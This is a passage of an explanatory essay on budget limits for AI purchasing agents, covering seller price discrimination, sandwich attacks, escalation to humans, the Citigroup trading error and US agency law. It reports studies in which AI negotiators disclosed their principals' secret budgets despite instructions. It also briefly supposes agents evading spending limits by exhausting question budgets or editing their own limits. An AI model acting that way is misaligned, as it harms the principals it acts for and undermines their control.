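Suppose a shop lists the printer at $189, or $210.12 with tax and shipping. The shop can set a different price for each customer, and it sees that this agent may pay up to $220. It raises the printer's price to $198.15, which brings the total to exactly $220. The purchase passes every check, but the principal pays $9.88 more than an ordinary visitor would.

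If the shop sees a $200 limit instead, it can't make the sale at its list price. If it breaks even on a total of $170, it does better to cut the price to $179.63, which makes the total exactly $200. A strict limit that the seller can see works like a final offer, so showing it isn't always bad for the buyer. But raising the limit to $220 makes the principal pay $20 more for the same printer at this shop.

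The earlier calculation of the best tolerance assumed that sellers charge the same whatever the limit is. If they don't, a tolerance can easily cost more than it gains. Suppose five of a company's 100 purchases have final totals between $200 and $220, and the company gains $15 from each one that goes through. A $20 tolerance on a $200 limit is worth $75. But if four of the other 95 sellers see the limit and charge $220 instead of $200, the tolerance costs the company $80.

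Many online shops post one price for everybody, and a shop that overcharges may lose the agent to a rival. The danger is therefore greatest where sellers negotiate or personalise prices, and where the agent cannot buy elsewhere.

### How sellers find out the budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of bargaining between AI agents, nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. They negotiated over 50 real products, such as cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

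| Buyer's model | Went over budget | Ever paid above retail with a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | No |
| o3 | 2.7% | No |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | Yes |

GPT-4o-mini had the best record of staying within budget but still overpaid. No model went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the risk in those cases was overpaying within the limit.

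Overpayment often began when the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyers had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it readily. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

Buyers also got smaller discounts as their budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. This is partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only close a deal at a discount. But the researchers also saw buyers with ample budgets accept the first price below their limit.

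Newer models still disclose their principals' limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, ran 17 open-weight models through 1,435 negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu wrote a simple rule-based negotiator that captured 70% of the available gain, where 0% means a deal exactly at the limit. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced its share of the gain to zero.

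The zero follows from the design, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit once it had that figure. Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit a known limit, so the loss would usually be smaller. The models also ran with reasoning off or set to low, and some were tiny. Liu tried extra instructions and a software guard on one model, and neither helped much.

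A seller can also work out what a buyer would pay without being told a number. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), AI agents shopped for headphones on behalf of customers who would pay between $50 and $500. Some agents got only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. Others got an exact budget and an order to keep it secret. A separate AI model then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay.

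The guess rose by about $100 for every extra $100 that the described customers would pay, but by only $21 with the secret budgets. Deleting every mention of the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions and hesitations were informative enough. The guesses were still off by $48 on average, and no seller used them to set a price. A principal who cares about this should probably give the agent a budget and the features they want, and leave out personal details such as their job and lifestyle.

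A buyer's offers can also reveal its budget. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent negotiated with three buyers whose budgets it couldn't see and who all had to open with similarly low bids. In one example after training, two buyers stopped raising their offers, so the seller sent its remaining messages to the third, who had the largest budget, and sold to that buyer.

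### The same problem on cryptocurrency exchanges

The best measurements of how bots exploit a visible tolerance come from Uniswap and similar exchanges, where they profit from the sandwich attacks described earlier. In an example from Heimbach and Wattenhofer, a trader swaps 10 X tokens for Y tokens in a pool holding 100 of each, with a 1% tolerance, and expects 9.066 Y.

1. A bot sees the pending trade and buys 0.524 Y for 0.529 X, which pushes up the price of Y.
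2. The trader's swap goes through and yields 8.975 Y, exactly 1% less than expected.
3. The swap pushes the price up further, and the bot sells its 0.524 Y for 0.635 X.

The bot makes 0.106 X before network fees, which is about 1% of the trade. It has taken more or less the whole tolerance.

To find the best setting, Heimbach and Wattenhofer compare the bot's two network fees with the trader's expected cost of failed trades, which is

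p/(1 − p) × (cost of a retry + price change before the retry)

where p is the chance that the trade fails at that tolerance. If failures cost less than the two fees, the trader should set the tolerance just below the two fees. Otherwise, the trader should set it equal to the expected cost of failing and accept that bots may attack.

With $4 fees, a retry costs about $1.50. The failure rates below are close to those in their simulation of the busiest currency pair, and the 0.2% price change is only an illustration:

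| | $10,000 trade | $100,000 trade |
|---|---|---|
| Two network fees | $8 | $8 |
| Chance of failing | 5% | 12% |
| Price change of 0.2% | $20 | $200 |
| Expected cost of failing | $1.13 | $27.48 |
| Best tolerance | Just under $8 (0.08%) | $27.48 (0.027%) |

No good setting prevents attacks on the larger trade. In the simulation, a bot could profitably attack 84% of the $100,000 trades under this rule and almost all of them under Uniswap's fixed 0.5% tolerance. But the rule reduced the average cost from 0.5% of the trade to 0.03%, because the bot could take much less in each attack.

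A bot has to pay $8 to use up someone's tolerance, but an online shop pays almost nothing to show one customer a higher price. So if the shop can see the limit and has no rival, almost any tolerance is worth taking. The principal should still show such a shop no more tolerance than a failed purchase would cost them.

### What happened when traders hid their orders

Many traders now send their orders through private channels so that bots can't see them. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied 534,198 Uniswap trades and found that private channels had practically eliminated losses to these bots in its sample, but warned that this might change.

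It did change, though hiding trades still helped a lot. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted 123,030 victims among public trades on Ethereum and 3,126 among private ones in November and December 2024. By its totals, that is about one public swap in 30 and one private swap in 2,800. Part of the gap may come from professional traders using private channels more, since they probably set tighter tolerances.

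In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) studied three years of trades that were supposed to be protected, on six blockchains. They found 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum trades and 28 million on Solana, where attackers kept about $345 million after fees. They found none on Arbitrum or Monad, although attacks did happen on two networks with similar protections.

Some of the ways in which protection failed could affect a shopping agent too:

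- **Combining partial information.** One Ethereum service hides each trader's tolerance and mixes in decoy trades. Another reveals selected details of each trade. Someone who watches both can match the records and pick out the real trades. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could trace to such services, 28% appeared in both, though this doesn't prove that the attackers got the information that way.
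- **Trusting approved insiders.** A third service shows full details to a vetted group of traders. It handled 62% of the traced victims.
- **Being predictable.** Three accounts on the Base network made nearly the same trade every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot placed its own trades around them, apparently without seeing any in advance. An office that reorders the same toner on the first of every month, at any price under its limit, has the same weakness.

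Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, worked out which partial information is dangerous. If bots know only a range for the size of a trade, the guaranteed profit from attacking depends entirely on the bottom of the range. With a 1% tolerance, a pool worth $1 million on the side the trader pays into and attack costs of $100, an attack is sure to pay only if the trade is known to be larger than about $9,900. It makes no difference whether the top of the range is $20,000 or $60,000. A hidden tolerance works the same way, so bots can treat it as the lowest value it might have. (A bot willing to gamble may still attack on a guess.)

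If the print shop knows the agent's limit is at least $200, it can charge $200 without risking the sale. Knowing only that the limit is at most $250 doesn't give it a safe price. Each payment that goes through also shows the shop that the limit is at least that amount, so an agent that returns to the same seller gradually reveals its limit.

### Compare the defences

The table uses the earlier example of a shop that breaks even on a total of $170 and will charge as much as it can get. The last column shows whether the agent could still buy the printer for $210.12 from a shop that charges everyone the same price.

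| Defence | What the first shop charges in total | The $210.12 printer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None, a visible $220 limit | $220 | Bought |
| No tolerance, a visible $200 limit | $200 | Refused |
| A hidden $220 limit | $210.12, its list price | Bought |
| Visible limits of $200 on the price and $220 on the total | $220 | Bought |
| A visible $220 limit and a rival asking $212 | Just under $212 | Bought |
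| A limit picked at random between $200 and $220 | $200 | Bought 49% of the time |

**Hiding the limit** costs little and performs well in the table, but a shop can find the limit by trial and error. If the shop knows the limit is between $200 and $264 and can see which payments fail, it can find the limit to within a dollar in six attempts. The agent should therefore give each shop one attempt before going elsewhere, even though it will sometimes lose a purchase over an honest mistake.

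Default settings can also reveal a hidden tolerance. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) reports that most Uniswap traders had a tolerance of about 1%, the default at the time. If every shopping agent came with a 10% tolerance, a shop that heard "$200" would know it could charge $220.

AP2's signed mandates let a principal hide a spending limit by **showing each party only what it must check**. The shop doesn't need to see an ordinary amount range, because that is in the payment mandate. But the shop's payment processor checks that mandate, so the principal has to trust the processor not to pass the figure on.

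The custom rule for the printer is worse in this respect, because the shop checks it and so has to see both limits. The shop signs the finished checkout before it checks the mandate, which gives some protection. But it could still cancel and quote a higher price, or remember the limits for next time. An agent should leave if its quote goes up after it has shown its mandate.

**Allowing the extra only for tax and shipping** makes no difference in the table, because the shop can raise a $189 price to $198.15 and stay within both limits. It helps at a shop that charges neither tax nor shipping, which could charge $220 under a single limit but only $200 under this rule. A better rule limits the agent to the shop's public price plus the actual tax and shipping. The agent can check the public price by loading the page from a browser that isn't logged in. The rule doesn't work where there is no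 public price, as with most business contracts, and a shop can still inflate the shipping charge.

**Comparing sellers** makes the limit matter less, because the agent can turn down a price within the limit if a rival charges less. Crypto trading provides some evidence for this. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) reports negligible exposure to sandwich attacks on CoWSwap, where professional traders compete to fill each batch of orders. CoWSwap also keeps orders private, so competition may not be the only reason.

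The agent must have all its quotes before it reveals anything, and it must not accept the first one under the limit. Comparing quotes won't keep the price down when only one airline has a seat left, or when rival shops use the same pricing software and all see the same limit. Sellers also have to compete by offering the buyer a better price. Lin and colleagues show that when bots bid against each other for the right to attack a trade, whoever sells that right collects the whole expected profit, and the victim gets nothing back. If shops paid a marketplace for access to agents with known limits, the marketplace could end up with the extra $20.

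**Varying the limit** works on the first shop because raising its total from $200 to $201 would gain it $1 but add a 5% chance of losing a sale worth $30. A shop that breaks even at $195 makes only $5 on a $200 sale, so it would charge $207.50 and accept a 37.5% chance of losing the sale.

Honest shops would lose sales, since the software would refuse the $210.12 printer about half the time. The software must also draw only once per purchase, as with the random rules for biased agents. For agents that haggle, *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes randomising the offers instead, with a mathematical guarantee on how much they reveal about the budget. That avoids random refusals at the checkout, but it doesn't help if the agent has already told the seller its limit.

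A household buying a printer probably only needs to hide its limit and get three quotes. Random limits make more sense for a company that buys often from a few suppliers, because those suppliers will eventually learn any fixed limit.

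## Send exceptions to a person and revise the limits

When a payment is over the limit, software can hold the purchase and ask a person whether to approve it. This is called *escalation*. If the agent had asked the principal about the $210.12 printer, they could have said in a few seconds whether the extra $10.12 was fine. Asking can prevent both wrong refusals and wrong payments, but it interrupts the person who has to answer.

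A tolerance lets an agent exceed a limit by a set amount without asking the principal. It makes sense for overruns that the principal would nearly always accept, because asking about them isn't worth the interruption.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the principal wants a purchase with probability p. If they want it, it is worth v more to them than it costs. If they don't, buying it loses them l. Asking a person takes time and attention worth c. Assume for now that the person answers correctly and in time.

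| Choice | Expected gain | With p = 0.9, v = $30, l = $40 and c = $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | pv − (1 − p)l | $23 |
| Refuse | 0 | $0 |
| Ask | pv − c | $24 |

Asking is better than paying when c is less than (1 − p)l, the expected loss that asking prevents, which is $4 here. Asking is better than refusing when c is less than pv, the expected value lost by refusing, which is $27.

With these figures, asking is best when p is between 10% and 92.5%. The software should pay above that range and refuse below it. If an interruption cost more than vl/(v + l), which is $17.14 here, asking would never be best.

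The same rule shows how a tolerance and a question can work together. In the earlier calculation for the printer, the principal's walk-away price was equally likely to be anywhere from $200 to $222, and a dollar overspent was as bad as a dollar of value missed. The best cap was $211. If the software can also ask, the best rule depends on the cost of a question:

| Cost of asking | Pay up to | Ask up to | Refuse above |
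|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $206.63 | $215.37 | $215.37 |
| $2 | $209.38 | $212.62 | $212.62 |
| $3 | $211.00 | Never ask | $211.00 |

If asking the principal a question costs $1 or $2, the agent should ask about the $210.12 printer. If it costs $3, the agent should buy the printer without asking, because a question saves only $2.75 on average even at a price of $211, where the principal's answer is hardest to guess.

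### A cap with an escape clause

Large companies have long combined limits with exceptions. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, explain company budgeting as a response to division managers who know more about their projects than head office does and have their own interests. According to Malenko's (2018) summary in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, the best procedure in their model gives the manager an initial spending limit, which the manager can raise at the risk of an audit. Without that risk, a manager who likes running large projects would claim that every project needed more money.

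Under this procedure, companies can still invest too little when the money would be very productive and too much when it wouldn't. Harris and Raviv (1998) later found in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* that head office should delegate more when investigating a project costs more. In the printer table, the amount the agent can spend without asking likewise rises from $206.63 to $211 as asking gets more expensive.

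Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add audits to the basic delegation model. The agent can still spend freely up to a cap, but if the right amount is far enough above the cap, the agent can ask for an audit, which reveals that amount and lets the agent spend it. They call this a threshold with an escape clause and prove that it is the best rule when an audit is cheap enough. The principal should never audit everything, however cheap the audit is.

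In the earlier example, the right amount for a printer was equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300, and the agent always wanted to spend $20 more than that. The best plain cap was $280. Suppose a check is as bad as missing the right amount by d dollars, and compare the plain cap with an escape clause:

| A check is as bad as missing by | Better rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Spend up to $110 freely, and check when the right amount is above $120 | 0.0023 |
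| $30 | Plain cap of $280 | 0.0087 |

The escape clause is the better rule here whenever d is below $20, the agent's bias. Each unchecked purchase below the cap misses the right amount by $20, so a cheaper check is worth making on most purchases. When the right amount is between $110 and $120, the agent can spend only $110, because the shortfall is smaller than the cost of checking.

In the model, the threat of punishment stops the agent from asking for an audit in those cases. An AI agent may not care about punishment, but the principal's software can discard requests too small to be worth a person's time.

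When audits cost somewhat more, Halac and Yared find that the principal may do better to audit only medium-sized requests and let the largest through unchecked. This saves on audits, but the unchecked amounts have to be far larger than needed so that agents with medium-sized needs don't claim them instead. The principal also has to stick to decisions that look wasteful once an audit has revealed the truth. If the principal can't commit to that, the escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. A principal who gives money to software has another reason not to let the largest requests through unchecked, because they may come from a misplaced decimal point.

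Whoever grants the exceptions also needs to want what the principal wants. *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) compares two ways for a society to limit its politicians. The faction in power either must stay within a fixed mandate or can go outside it if the opposing faction agrees. Exceptions by consent work better when politicians' bias is small compared with the disagreement between the factions, because the factions can respond to emergencies while keeping each other in check. When the bias is large, the strict mandate works better, because both factions will agree to something that society doesn't want.

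A company has the same problem if the employee who asked for a new laptop also approves the agent's request to exceed the laptop budget. Someone responsible for the budget should decide, and there should be a final limit that the employee and the approver can't waive, even together.

It also helps to define exceptions in advance. Halac and Yared write that Germany used to allow breaches of its fiscal rule for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 the clause has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve a plan for paying back the excess. For an agent, "if the old printer has failed and no suitable one under $200 can arrive by tomorrow" is similarly more specific than "if it's important".

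### The trader who clicked past 711 warnings

Escalation works only if the person reads the question. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains how, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion.

The trader typed 58 million into the unit-quantity box instead of the dollar-value box, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the order's value, but its price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

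A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and one button overrode them all. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only that the system couldn't find the total because market data was missing.

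| Stage | What happened | Amount still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | 349 shares in 13 countries | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual shares | Stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing the $196 billion total | Trader clicked OK | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | Stopped $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Stopped $163 billion | About $25 billion |

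The trading program was selling the shares in small pieces over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million, after 30% discounts for settling.

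The people monitoring for such errors did no better than the trader. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order. The bank's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup added a $4 billion block in London 11 days after the error. That limit is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so even a very loose hard limit would have caught the error.

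One incident can't show how often people ignore warnings. But the trader also approved a final box that displayed $196 billion, so having to scroll through the whole list might not have helped.

### What to block and what to ask about

A hard block should apply to any spending the principal can't imagine approving. For a household, that might be a $900 printer or a monthly total far above any before it. The software should also refuse a purchase when it can't work out the final total. When data was missing, Citigroup's system only added a warning to a list the trader could override.

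The software should ask the person when they know something it doesn't, such as whether getting the printer tomorrow is worth another $11. The question should include the facts needed to decide: "Printer, $210.12 with tax and shipping. Your limit is $200. A slower one costs $199." The software shouldn't list payments it has already blocked among the things that need an answer, and no button should approve several unrelated purchases at once.

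The rule for asking changes if the person doesn't always read the question. Suppose they approve every wanted purchase but catch only a share q of the unwanted ones. Asking is then better than paying only if c is below q(1 − p)l. With the figures from the first example, q must exceed 75%. If the person approves everything without looking, asking costs $3 and prevents no unwanted purchases.

The principal can measure q by occasionally sending the person a request they ought to refuse, with no real payment behind it. Someone who catches only 75% of these would catch 11 in a row about 4% of the time, so 11 out of 11 is decent evidence that the person's catch rate is above 75%. The person should know that some requests are tests, but not which ones.

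The number of questions probably also affects q. For example, an agent might propose 100 purchases over the limit, each with v = $30 and l = $40. The principal wants 90% of the first 50 and 60% of the other 50. The person catches every unwanted purchase if asked about 50, but only 70% of them if asked about all 100.

| Policy | Gain compared with paying for everything |
|---|---|
| Ask about all 100, if the person stayed fully attentive | $700 |
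| Ask about all 100, with 70% caught | $400 |
| Ask about the 50 doubtful ones and pay for the rest | $650 |

The easy questions gain at most $1 each, but the tiredness they cause costs nearly $5 on each doubtful one. The drop from 100% to 70% is invented, but the principal could measure their own with test requests. The drop means that each question, besides taking a minute to answer, can make the next answer worse.

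### Give the agent a budget of questions

One way to protect people's attention is to limit how often an agent can ask questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on eight AI models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and shopping. Other AI models played the customers, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The agents could ask either unlimited questions or at most one, two or three.

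The researchers also scored how much the questions burdened the customer. Each question counted as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. The AI model that did the scoring agreed with human raters in 90% of comparisons.

| Most questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
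|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is more useful to a principal. Agents completed many tasks without asking any questions, so the total looks good under any limit. Agents limited to one question got only half of the improvement that asking could provide.

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%, so a limit on questions, like a limit on money, works better when software enforces it. Models also differed a lot in how much they gained by asking. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. The three models that gained the most per unit of attention did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

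Two people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and 75% of the time they judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring. The questions' word count predicted their judgments little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones, which is a reason to leave out the question about the 12-cent overrun and keep an extra sentence in the one about the slower printer.

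Zhang and colleagues then had the agent review each question before asking it, against a record of everything the customer had already told it. This reduced the demand on the customer's attention by another 13% with little loss of score. Reviewing questions without the record made things worse. In the shopping tasks, the review sometimes blocked a necessary question because the agent had mistaken options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences. Customers there held back about seven requirements each, and even agents with no limit discovered only 31% of them.

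The results depend on how much information customers volunteer. With a limit of one question, the review raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what it asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the original test instructions. Because the customers were simulated, the results don't account for people getting tired and approving things without reading them.

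In the experiment, an agent that had used up its questions carried on without asking, and the confirmations that a company's own policy required didn't count towards the question limit. A principal should also exempt required confirmations, but be careful about letting the agent carry on. An agent with no questions left can choose the colour of a printer by itself, but it should treat a payment over the spending limit as refused. Otherwise it could get around the spending limit by wasting its questions first.

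### Approve one purchase without raising the limit

If the principal approves the $210.12 printer, the easy way to let it through is to raise the limit to $220, but somebody then has to remember to lower it again. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile, Citigroup changed a control so that it suspended trading in a share after a 15% price move instead of 5%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the trading error two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the trader's orders.

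A one-off approval avoids this. *Provable Authority*, by the company ChainIT, describes a design in which the person approves an exact transaction, including the payer, the payee, the amount and the fees. Software hashes these details, much as AP2 does with a checkout, so changing any of them invalidates the approval. The agent gets a credential that works once and soon expires. The record of its standing authority doesn't change, so the next printer over $200 needs a new approval. This is a vendor's design with no test results, but the principle is easy to copy with an approval such as "$210.12 to this shop for this printer, valid until 5 p.m."

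The approved purchase also has to come out of some budget. If an agent has $500 for the month and the principal approves an unusual $400 purchase from it, the agent may have to refuse routine purchases for weeks. Malenko studies this problem in a company where projects keep arriving. In the best arrangement, head office gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time. The manager pays for small projects from this account. Head office audits large projects and pays for them separately, so they don't reduce the account balance.

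Head office should audit a large project even if the account could cover it. A small project needs no audit, because a manager who wastes money on it has less left for later. An audit already prevents exaggeration, so head office doesn't also need to shrink the account. If several kinds of audit are available, head office should use the more thorough and expensive ones on larger projects.

This depends on the manager caring about next month's projects. An AI agent that doesn't care about them may empty the account on the first day, so the principal still needs a cap on each purchase and perhaps on each week's spending. The principal should also cap the total of separately approved purchases, because a series of individually reasonable exceptions could cost more than the budget.

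### When nobody answers

The agent has to ask for an exception before it tries to pay, because a card issuer decides within seconds and a person may take hours to reply. It should also tell the person when the offer ends and what will happen if they don't reply.

The best default is whichever of paying and refusing would have been better without the question. In the first example, paying is better if p is above l/(v + l), or about 57%. The default also affects whether to ask at all. Suppose the message costs the person $3 of attention whether or not they reply in time, and p is 0.9:

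- If silence means no, asking beats simply paying only if the person replies in time more than 96% of the time.
- If silence means yes, a reply rate above 75% is enough.

Treating silence as approval is dangerous when an attacker might control the agent, because the attacker can send the request at 3 a.m., when the principal is probably asleep. A principal could allow it for small overruns at shops they already use, where they would otherwise have set a tolerance. Requests for larger amounts should lapse if the principal doesn't answer.

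Often the agent can get more time instead. It can ask the shop to reserve the printer, book a fare the principal can cancel for free, or pass the question to a second person with the authority to answer. If none of those is possible, it can buy the $199 printer, as long as the principal has said a slower one will do. An agent shouldn't send the same question every ten minutes, since that trains people to tap yes just to stop the messages.

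### Change the limits from the record

Unlike a strict cap, escalation leaves a record of each purchase requested above the limit and whether it was approved. The principal can sort the requests by size and see where approvals change to refusals.

The rule for asking then determines where to set the limit. With l = $40 and c = $3, asking stops being worthwhile once the principal would approve more than 92.5% of the purchases. If they approve nearly every request between $200 and $210, they should raise the limit to $210. But it takes 39 straight approvals to be reasonably sure that their true approval rate is above 92.5%, because someone who approves exactly 92.5% of requests would approve 39 in a row about one time in twenty.

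A long run of approvals could also mean that the person has stopped reading. The principal can check which is true by using the test requests or by asking the person a month later whether they were glad to have the purchases. If sellers can see the limit, raising it can lead them to charge more, so the approval rate at the old limit may not hold at the new one.

To decide whether to lower the limit, the principal has to review payments the agent made without asking, such as a random sample of purchases between $180 and $200. If more than 7.5% were unwanted, the agent should have asked. The principal can lower a limit on weaker evidence than they would need to raise it, because an unnecessary question wastes at most $3, while a limit that is too high can lose $40 on each unwanted purchase.

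Economic theory gives a reason to adjust the limit in this direction. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek 2004) models a principal who works with a long series of agents, one at a time, who all have the same known bias. The principal can overrule any of them but keeps to a rule, because breaking it would make later agents less candid. As in the basic model, the best rule in many cases is a cap that rises as the bias shrinks. But the principal should never remove the cap entirely, because an agent with any upward bias will sometimes want more than the principal could ever need, and a cap at that point blocks nothing the principal would want.

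A series of agents with identical preferences is a fair description of one AI model starting each task afresh. But the theoretical model assumes the principal knows the bias from the start. In practice they have to estimate it, for example by comparing what the agent spent with what they would have spent themselves. If the differences average $20 and typically vary by $50, then 25 purchases put the true bias between about $0 and $40, and 100 purchases narrow it to between $10 and $30. On the $100 to $300 printer scale, the best plain cap is $300 minus the bias, so after 25 purchases it could be anywhere from $260 to $300. The principal has to start the estimate again with each new version of the AI model.

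Malenko considers a version of the model in which head office can see how projects turned out. The best rule then tops up the manager's account according to performance. A company with several agents could similarly give more money to those whose purchases people were happy with. It would have to count the good purchases an agent failed to make as well as the bad ones it made, or the most cautious agent would get the largest budget.

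Every change to a limit needs an owner, a reason and an end date, after which the old limit returns unless somebody renews the change. Citigroup's policy required approval for changes to one of its maximum order sizes, but the PRA found that traders had changed it 985 times without approval between January 2020 and February 2021. An agent that can edit its own limit, or ask a colleague's agent to edit it, could make that many changes in a minute.

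## Settle who pays when the agent exceeds its authority

Suppose the principal set a limit of $200, and the agent bought the $210.12 printer anyway. If the shop takes the printer back for a full refund, nobody loses much. Otherwise, the principal, the shop, the bank or the company that provides the agent has to bear the loss. In the US the principal usually bears it, unless they placed the limit with somebody who had a duty to enforce it.

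### What the agent had permission to do

US courts often follow the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars. Its third edition defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else under their control (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). Software isn't a person, so a court might treat an AI agent as its user's tool, or treat the company that runs it as the agent. Even so, the law firm Goodwin expects courts to fall back on common-law principles like these where payment statutes leave gaps (*Authorizing Agentic Payments*).

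An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. This authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy petrol at the principal's expense. Someone hired to buy rare gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that waives the principal's right to a trial over unrelated childhood bullying by the seller.

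Sales tax looks a lot like the petrol, because the principal can't buy a printer from this shop without paying it. An agent told "up to $200" could therefore argue that the limit applied to the price before tax. But if the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts, even if most people would read it differently. If the principal has always used "$200" to mean everything included in a year of chats with the agent, the agent can't use the ordinary reading.

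| What the principal wrote | Did the agent have actual authority to pay $210.12? |
|---|---|
| "Up to $200 in total, including tax and shipping" | No |
| "Up to $200" | Arguable |
| "Around $200" | Probably |
| "Price up to $200, total up to $220" | Yes |

Writing down a tolerance helps the agent finish the job, but it therefore also makes the $210.12 payment the principal's own act, and the principal gives up any complaint that the agent overspent. A principal who wants the tolerance to cover only arithmetic errors should say so, because otherwise they have authorised the agent to use all of it.

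If the mandate doesn't mention overruns, the principal's past behaviour can help determine whether they are allowed. DeMott's *Ratification* quotes a comment in the Restatement, whose drafting she led, that it matters whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and let them pass. A principal who has accepted three totals of about $210 without complaint may have created a tolerance by accident. This is a reason to state in one-off approvals that they cover a single purchase.

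### What the shop could reasonably believe

An agent can bind the principal even when it has broken its instructions. It has *apparent authority* if the shop reasonably believes it is allowed to make the purchase and that belief comes from something the principal did. Giving the agent a working card probably counts. Telling the agent to stop doesn't always end apparent authority, which lasts until the shop can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized.

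A shop can reasonably believe that the agent may pay $210.12 if it has seen only a valid card, but not if it has seen a signed $200 limit. Hiding the limit therefore weakens the principal's position in a dispute, though it also keeps the shop from pricing up to the limit. For most purchases, the lower price is probably worth more than the stronger position, since disputes are rare and the bank can enforce the limit without telling the shop.

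Under the American Law Institute's text, a principal who stays hidden by having the agent shop in its own name still can't rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than a seller would otherwise have expected.

A human agent who goes beyond their authority breaks a duty to the principal, who can claim the loss from the agent. An AI agent has no money, so the principal has to claim against the company that provides it. That company's terms of service may rule this out.

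### Keeping the printer

A principal can also approve an unauthorised purchase afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The law then treats the purchase as if the agent had been authorised to make it. Under California's Civil Code, as reproduced by Public.Law, a principal can ratify a purchase by accepting or keeping its benefit if spoken authorisation would have been enough for that purchase, but only if the principal knows what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, requires that the principal consciously decided to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events.

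A principal who sees the $210.12 charge and then uses the printer for a month has probably ratified the purchase. One who unpacked it before seeing the total probably hasn't, but should object soon after finding out. DeMott writes that silence can count as consent when past dealings have led the seller to expect an objection.

She also describes a case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then accepted $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had thereby approved the settlement. A Colorado appeals court held that this didn't clearly follow. By the same reasoning, a principal who accepts compensation for an agent's mistake hasn't necessarily approved the purchase.

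Ratification can be unfair to the shop, because the principal can wait to see whether printers get cheaper before deciding. DeMott adds that it would be even more unfair if the principal could accept the attractive part of a deal and reject the rest, for example by keeping the printer and refusing to pay the last $10.12.

### Debit cards and transfers from a consumer's account

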